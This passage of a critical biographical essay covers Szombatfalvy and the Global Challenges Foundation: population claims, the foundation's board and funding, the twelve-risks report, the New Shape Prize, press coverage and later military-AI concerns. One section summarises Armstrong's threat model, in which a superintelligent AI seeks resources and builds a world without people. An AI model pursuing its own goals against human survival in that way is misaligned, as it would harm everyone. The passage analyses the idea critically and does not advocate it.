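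Others have since tried to supply the missing design. Bummel (2018), in *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century*, proposes a world legislature with one assembly for states and another for citizens, which together could pass binding laws. Two assemblies can block each other's abuses but may also decide more slowly, and slowness was one of Szombatfalvy's complaints about treaties. Augusto Lopez-Claros, Maja Groff and Arthur Dahl, who shared his foundation's New Shape Prize in 2018, proposed an international security force and courts that regularly make binding decisions, according to the Bahá'í World News Service's *Imagining UN's evolution, global governance specialists collaborate*.

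### Population and the right to have children

A supranational body might also have a say in how many children people have. Szombatfalvy complained that sovereign states could block outside attempts to influence population growth, and a diagram in his book lists the lack of global population policies among the world's problems. He wrote that rapid population growth was no country's internal affair, and he denied that women have a human right to more than two children.

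He named much milder measures: education, better health care, family planning and more jobs for women. He did not propose a legal limit of two children. But he mentioned China as the exception to the world's failure to take serious measures, and said nothing there about the forced abortions and sterilisations under its one-child policy.

He also funded the Overpopulation Project, a research group at the University of Gothenburg. His foundation gave it a two-year grant for 2018 and 2019, and he made a private donation in 2021. Andersson, Götmark and colleagues thank him for this support in *Growing populations increase the risk of pandemics*, where they call the grant generous but don't state the sum. He treated overpopulation as a cause of the mega-problems and called climate change the greatest threat humanity had ever faced, so they are not quite right to say that his book placed overpopulation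 above other existential threats.

The claim about two children conflicts with several human rights texts, none of which sets a maximum number of children. In 1968 a United Nations conference in Tehran declared that parents have a basic right to decide freely and responsibly on the number and spacing of their children. The 1979 convention on discrimination against women gives women and men the same right to decide, and the 1994 Cairo conference on population added that the decision must be free from coercion.

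A defender of Szombatfalvy could point to the word "responsibly". Patrícia Dérer, a member of the Overpopulation Project, makes a similar point in *More and more people living on the planet is cause for concern*, an interview with Sarkadi. She says family size is only partly a personal decision, because each new life affects the environment. But people can have a duty to consider others and still have the right to decide. If a woman has no right to have a third child, a government needs much less justification for punishing her for having one. Dérer herself distances family planning from China's policy and from violent sterilisation, and the Overpopulation Project calls access to affordable contraception a fundamental human right.

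Szombatfalvy did not need the claim anyway. Dérer cites Iran, where a voluntary programme with free contraceptives and mobile clinics helped cut the fertility rate from six children per woman to two in less than 15 years from 1988. In *FN bör ha som mål att bromsa folkökningen* (Svenska Dagbladet, 2018), Frank Götmark and seven co-signers cite an estimate that 214 million women in poorer countries wanted contraceptives but could not get them. Helping these women would increase their freedom and lower birth rates.

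Critics also dispute that population is the main problem. Hinton and Collste (2024), in *De rikas konsumtion föröder naturen*, blame overconsumption instead. Figures in Szombatfalvy's own book support them, at least in the short run. He compares the richest and poorest countries, each group with 15 per cent of the world's people. The rich countries emitted 12.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and their population grew by 0.36 per cent a year, compared with 0.4 tonnes and 2.26 per cent in the poor countries. At those rates, population growth added about five times as much carbon dioxide in the rich countries as in the poor ones.

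The result depends on the poor staying poor. In their reply to the critics, which appears in Collste, Hinton and colleagues' *Biodiversity and the roles of human population and consumption*, Andersson and Götmark ask whether the poor will agree to that. Szombatfalvy didn't expect them to. If people in the poorest countries emitted 3 tonnes each, like the middle group in his table, their population growth would add about one and a half times as many emissions as population growth among the rich.

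He warned that the world's population, then 6.8 billion, would double in two generations if it kept growing at the same rate. Growth has slowed since then, and Resilience (2026) puts the population at 8.3 billion. According to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), the United Nations' 2024 projections show a peak of just over 10 billion in the 2080s, followed by a decline, and more than half of all countries are already below the replacement level of 2.1 births per woman. In 2018 the United Nations was forecasting 11.2 billion for 2100. The forecast he quoted for 2050, 9 to 10 billion, has held up better than his warning because it already assumed falling birth rates. Africa remains the main exception to the slowdown. Andersson and colleagues cite a projected rise there from 1.4 billion people to 3.9 billion by 2100.

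## The Global Challenges Foundation: money, people and projects

In his book, Szombatfalvy called for a decision-making body above states, but he knew of no detailed design for one. In 2012 he started the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm to find such a design and to make politicians and the public more aware of the risks. The foundation introduced itself to the press on 25 March 2013, when he was 85.

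### The endowment and the board

Two days earlier, Andreas Cervenka had reported in Svenska Dagbladet that Szombatfalvy was giving away half a billion kronor, about half his fortune. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, he donated SEK 500 million in 2012, but he seems to have paid in stages. The press release that Pamlin (2013) posted on his blog as *Global Challenges Foundation now official* lists about SEK 250 million as paid so far, with the same amount to follow "if need be". Business Insider Nordic put the gift at more than half a billion in 2016, so he had presumably paid the rest by then.

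SEK 500 million is a small endowment for changing how the world makes decisions. If the foundation spent 4 per cent of it each year, roughly the return a cautious investor hopes to earn after inflation, its annual budget would be SEK 20 million, or about $2 million. That is enough for a small staff, some reports and a few grants, so the foundation needed people whom governments and researchers would listen to.

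Margot Wallström and Johan Rockström joined the board in March 2013. Wallström, a former EU commissioner and Swedish minister, became the foundation's spokesperson and brought political contacts. She became Sweden's foreign minister in 2014. Rockström, then director of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, brought expertise in environmental science. He said in the press release that science clearly showed the need for a worldwide shift to sustainability, which required "a global management structure". Science can show that emissions must fall, but whether that requires a new world institution is a political judgement.

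Most of the others came from finance or financial journalism. Björn Franzon, the Affärsvärlden commentator whom Szombatfalvy had contacted in 1973, was on the board by 2013. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, Mats Andersson joined while he was running the Fourth Swedish National Pension Fund. Christer Jacobsson had been chief executive and chief analyst of the investment bank Alfred Berg.

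These ties were still present in 2026, when four of the board's seven members had worked for Affärsvärlden, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Organisation*. One of them, Magnus Angenfelt, ranked Szombatfalvy third among the world's investors in 2014. He may have joined the board long after he made the ranking, but the connection is another reason to treat it with some caution.

Jens Orback later became executive director. He had been Sweden's minister for democracy, integration and gender equality from 2004 to 2006 and had then led the Olof Palme International Centre, the Swedish labour movement's organisation for international work. Fredrik Karlsson was director in 2019, when the foundation had 15 employees, according to Participedia's *Global Challenges Foundation* (2019).

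### Twelve risks

In February 2015 the foundation published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, also known as *12 Risks with infinite impact*. Its main authors were Dennis Pamlin, the foundation's project manager, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that closed in 2024. Armstrong wrote the chapter on the risks themselves, and Pamlin wrote and edited the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led the institute, made the collaboration possible. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, helped develop the method for choosing the risks.

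Pamlin and Armstrong thanked Szombatfalvy for his guidance "on all levels", but their list differed from his. They looked for dangers that could have an "infinite impact", meaning that all human life ends or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They left out dangers that nobody could do anything about, such as nearby gamma-ray bursts. Participants at two workshops in January 2014 then discussed the selection and added the collapse of the global economic or social system.

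Climate change, ecological catastrophe and nuclear war matched three of Szombatfalvy's four mega-problems. Pamlin and Armstrong treated poverty, the fourth, as an underlying trend. They did the same with population growth, which they excluded because it had no direct large-scale impact of its own. The foundation's report also included bad global governance, such as a world dictatorship, which was the main danger in his own plan.

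The authors defined an "infinite threshold" as damage severe enough to start a chain of events that could end in an infinite impact. They put the chance of climate change reaching the threshold within 200 years at 5 per cent, and the chance of an infinite impact at 0.01 per cent. On these figures, 1 in 500 cases in which warming reached the threshold would lead to an infinite impact.

The figures are weak, and the authors called them placeholders. Some rest on data, such as the estimate that asteroids at least 5 km wide strike about once every 20 million years, or a 1 in 200,000 chance per century. Others are little more than experts' guesses. The authors gave no probability of an infinite impact for three of the twelve risks.

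### What the foundation said about AI

The highest figure was for artificial intelligence, which Szombatfalvy's book had not listed. Armstrong argued that people could not easily control an AI far more intelligent than themselves. Such an AI would probably try to gain more intelligence and resources, since both make almost any goal easier to achieve. Unless its goals included human survival, it would end up building a world without people. For this reason, he considered AI the only one of the twelve risks more likely to cause extinction than lesser damage. He also thought such an AI could help people deal with most of the other risks.

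One objection is that developers do not pick an AI's goals at random. They train it to be useful to people, so a conclusion that holds for "almost any goal" may not hold for the goals it actually has. The reply is that training helps only if it reliably produces the intended goals, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

The report put the probability of an infinite impact from AI at 0–10 per cent over 100 years, and gave the same range for the threshold. The range mainly shows that the experts disagreed or did not know. Because it starts at zero, it cannot show whether the danger exceeds Szombatfalvy's limit for negligible risks.

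The argument was Armstrong's, and according to a notice in the report, its opinions are not necessarily the foundation's. In his signed preface, Szombatfalvy names nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and super-volcanoes, but not AI. He writes that some of the risks may "sound like pure science fiction" but should be included because many scientists take them seriously. The remark fits his general approach to risk, but it is too vague to count as a view on AI, since he may have had AI, nanotechnology or both in mind.

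The preface defines risk as the possible damage multiplied by its probability, although his book had rejected this calculation for losses that money cannot repair.

### Extinction and car crashes

Nastranis notes that the foundation produced its 2016 annual report with two Oxford groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project. Based on the report, The Atlantic wrote in April 2016 that the average American was more than five times as likely to die in a human extinction event as in a car crash.

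The comparison assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which compounds to 9.5 per cent over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The annual figure is an assumption from the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government. Its lead author, the economist Nicholas Stern, thought the welfare of future people should count as much as that of people alive today, except that future people might never exist. He used the 0.1 per cent to account for that possibility.

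The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1 per cent was an assumption Stern needed for his model, not a figure he derived from a study of the dangers. If he had chosen 0.01 per cent, the risk over a century would be about 1 per cent, and the average American would be about as likely to die in a car crash as in an extinction event. About 0.011 per cent of Americans died on the roads in 2015, which makes the assumed extinction risk nine times as high, not the five times claimed. Five to six times fits the worldwide rate of road deaths better.

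The 9.5 per cent figure also fits poorly with the foundation's report from the year before. Apart from AI, the probabilities of an infinite impact in that report add up to less than 0.2 per cent. The total reaches 9.5 per cent only if AI is put near the top of its range or the risks for which the report gives no figures are assigned high probabilities. Szombatfalvy had complained that nobody published estimates of the worst outcomes. His foundation published some, but the most widely quoted one was an assumption taken from an economic model.

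### The New Shape Prize

In November 2016 the foundation offered $5 million for new models of global decision-making. Proposals could be up to 9,250 words long, in any of six languages, and the best one would receive at least $1 million, according to WNYC's *Win $1 Million For Your Bright Idea To Fix The World* (2017). The foundation originally planned to close the competition in May 2017 and announce the results that November. But the competition stayed open until September and drew 2,702 entries from 122 countries, according to Common Home of Humanity's *Global Challenges Foundation*.

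About 60 entries reached the semi-final and 14 the final. A jury of nine, chaired by the political scientist Maria Ivanova, picked three winners, according to McCormack Speaks' *Professor Maria Ivanova Served as Chair of Jury for a $5 million*. Szombatfalvy attended the award ceremony in Stockholm on 29 May 2018. Each winning proposal received $600,000, so none received the promised $1 million. The foundation paid out $1.8 million in total, 36 per cent of the $5 million originally offered.

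The reason for the lower sum is unclear. Democracy Without Borders, whose director Andreas Bummel was among the unsuccessful semi-finalists, noted the difference but did not explain it. The jury may have found no entry good enough for the top prize, which would fit the equal awards. Arthur Dahl, one of the winners, nevertheless wrote in *New Shape Forum, Stockholm* that his team "came in first".

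The foundation may also have wanted to keep money for developing the ideas. In June 2018 it started the New Shape Process, in which five international working groups were to refine them (Paris Peace Forum, *The New Shape Process (NSP)*, 2018). The foundation could have paid the full prize, about SEK 46 million at the November 2016 exchange rate, but that was more than two years' spending at 4 per cent of the endowment and would have left less for everything else.

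The winning proposal closest to Szombatfalvy's plan came from Augusto Lopez-Claros, Maja Groff and Dahl. They wanted a new United Nations Charter under which voters would elect the General Assembly directly, a second chamber would represent civil society, and the UN would have a standing army. They turned the proposal into a book in 2020. Szombatfalvy did not want to make democracy a condition. An elected assembly goes further than he did and raises the difficulty he had foreseen with countries such as China.

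Natalie Samarasinghe's *A truly global partnership* was more modest. She proposed opening the UN's existing decision-making bodies to businesses, voluntary organisations and young people's representatives. This would be easier for governments to accept, but it would not stop a state from ignoring the result. Samarasinghe later became one of the foundation's advisers.

Soushiant Zanganehpour won with *AI-supported global governance through bottom-up deliberation*. He wanted to move decisions away from a single centre by using new technology and institutions that let ordinary people propose and discuss policies. If a million people around the world each submit a page, no committee can read them all, but software can translate the pages, group similar ideas and draft proposals for people to improve or reject.

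Later research suggests that part of this can work. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had an AI system write statements of common ground for small groups in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The harder problems are political, because whoever controls the software can influence which ideas people see, and an agreement among citizens does not bind their governments. By Szombatfalvy's standard, the proposal improves how people make decisions but leaves open who would enforce them.

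No government has adopted any of the three models. Adoption was probably too much to expect, since the states that would have to give up power had no part in the competition. But the prize did give Szombatfalvy several detailed designs, which his book had lacked.

### How the press covered him

Foreign journalists mostly wrote about the foundation when it published an alarming number or offered a large sum of money. In February 2015 The Guardian reported on the twelve risks under the headline "Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'". Szombatfalvy's book did not list either danger among the mega-problems, and the headline did not mention climate change, which worried him most.

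The prize changed the emphasis of the press coverage. Reuters asked, "Want to solve global crises?" and presented the competition as a search for fresh ideas. National Public Radio in the United States, whose story WNYC carried, called Szombatfalvy a "Swedish billionaire" who would pay at least a million for a new world order. Its reporter asked an outsider, the economist Abhijit Banerjee, who agreed that the world needed to change the way it was run. The Nigerian newspaper ThisDay put more weight on the dangers, naming climate change, weapons of mass destruction and extreme poverty in the opening sentence of *Reshape Global Cooperation to Tackle Risks to Humanity, Foundation Urges* (2016).

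Hungarian media presented Szombatfalvy as a successful emigrant. Daily News Hungary described his escape and his investment record. It also reported the view, absent from most headlines, that inequality required radical measures and that the world's rich should take more responsibility.

The foundation also drew press coverage with opinion surveys in 2014, 2017 and 2018. On the same day, Reuters led its story on the 2017 survey with the finding that eight in ten people considered climate change a catastrophic risk, while The Independent reported that seven in ten Britons supported "world government". The second finding appears to offer only weak support for Szombatfalvy's belief that informed voters would accept limits on sovereignty, because people can tell a pollster that the world needs a stronger authority without giving anything up. The real test would be whether voters accepted a decision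 that went against their own country.

The Guardian's 2018 article on the winners, which referred to a "$1.8m prize", appeared in a section of its website named after the foundation. This suggests a commercial partnership rather than independent reporting.

### The foundation after 2022

Szombatfalvy died in August 2022. Jan Andersson, a former editor-in-chief of Affärsvärlden and head of research at Alfred Berg, now chairs the board. Rockström moved from the board to an advisory role in February 2025 (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025), leaving no natural scientist on the board. Anja Olin Pape, who had worked for the foundation for six years, took over as executive director on 1 July 2026 (Global Challenges Foundation, *Anja Olin Pape appointed new Executive Director of GCF*, 2026). Orback remains as strategic adviser. The secretariat has shrunk from 15 people in 2019 to seven, one of whom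 is on parental leave.

The foundation's aims have also become more cautious. In 2013 it wanted to speed up the creation of a "global legal system". Its present mission, according to its *About* page, is to "facilitate the changes needed in global governance", and it works mainly by supporting other organisations and research. One longer commitment is a course on global challenges at the Stockholm School of Economics, which started in 2016 and was to reach about 3,000 students over at least ten years.

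The list of threats has changed more than once. In 2019, according to Participedia, the foundation still named Szombatfalvy's four mega-problems and population growth. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), which the foundation published in December 2025 according to the Planetary Security Initiative (2026), has a different selection:

| Threat | Book, 2009 | Twelve risks, 2015 | Foundation's list, 2019 | Report for 2026 |
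|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Other environmental damage | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| War or weapons of mass destruction | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Poverty | yes | as a trend | yes | no |
| Population growth | as a cause | as a trend | yes | no |
| Artificial intelligence | no | yes | no | military use |
| Asteroids | no | yes | no | yes |
| Natural pandemics | no | yes | no | no |

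Armstrong had worried about an AI that pursued its own goals. AI has returned in the 2026 report, but as software that analyses intelligence for military commanders and recommends what they should do. Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, wrote the article on it. Supporters expect better targeting and fewer casualties. Garcia fears that such systems will speed up a crisis until leaders approve an attack before they understand what is happening. Machine learning systems can also fail in situations unlike those in their training data, and wars produce many such situations.

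Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to doubt the false alarm of 1983, but an officer with only a few seconds and a computer recommending a response might not doubt a similar one.

Garcia considers AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons the gravest danger. In the same report, Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute finds the subject important but is arguably more concerned about the growing overlap between conventional and nuclear forces, because an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Military AI would probably have to set off a nuclear war to kill 10 per cent of humanity, so it is better understood as increasing the risk of nuclear war than as a separate catastrophic risk.

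More than 50 states have endorsed a declaration on responsible military use of AI, but they face no penalty for breaking it. Szombatfalvy saw the same weakness in climate agreements. Orback (2026), in *Forward*, calls a binding agreement on autonomous weapons both urgent and difficult. The foundation itself does little work on AI. None of its staff has AI as a main responsibility, and the subject seems to fall mostly under the peace and security programme. Michael Wernstedt, who took over that programme in early 2026, mentioned autonomous weapons only briefly in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Acting head of Common Security, Michael Wernstedt* (2026), in connection with the foundation's work on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.
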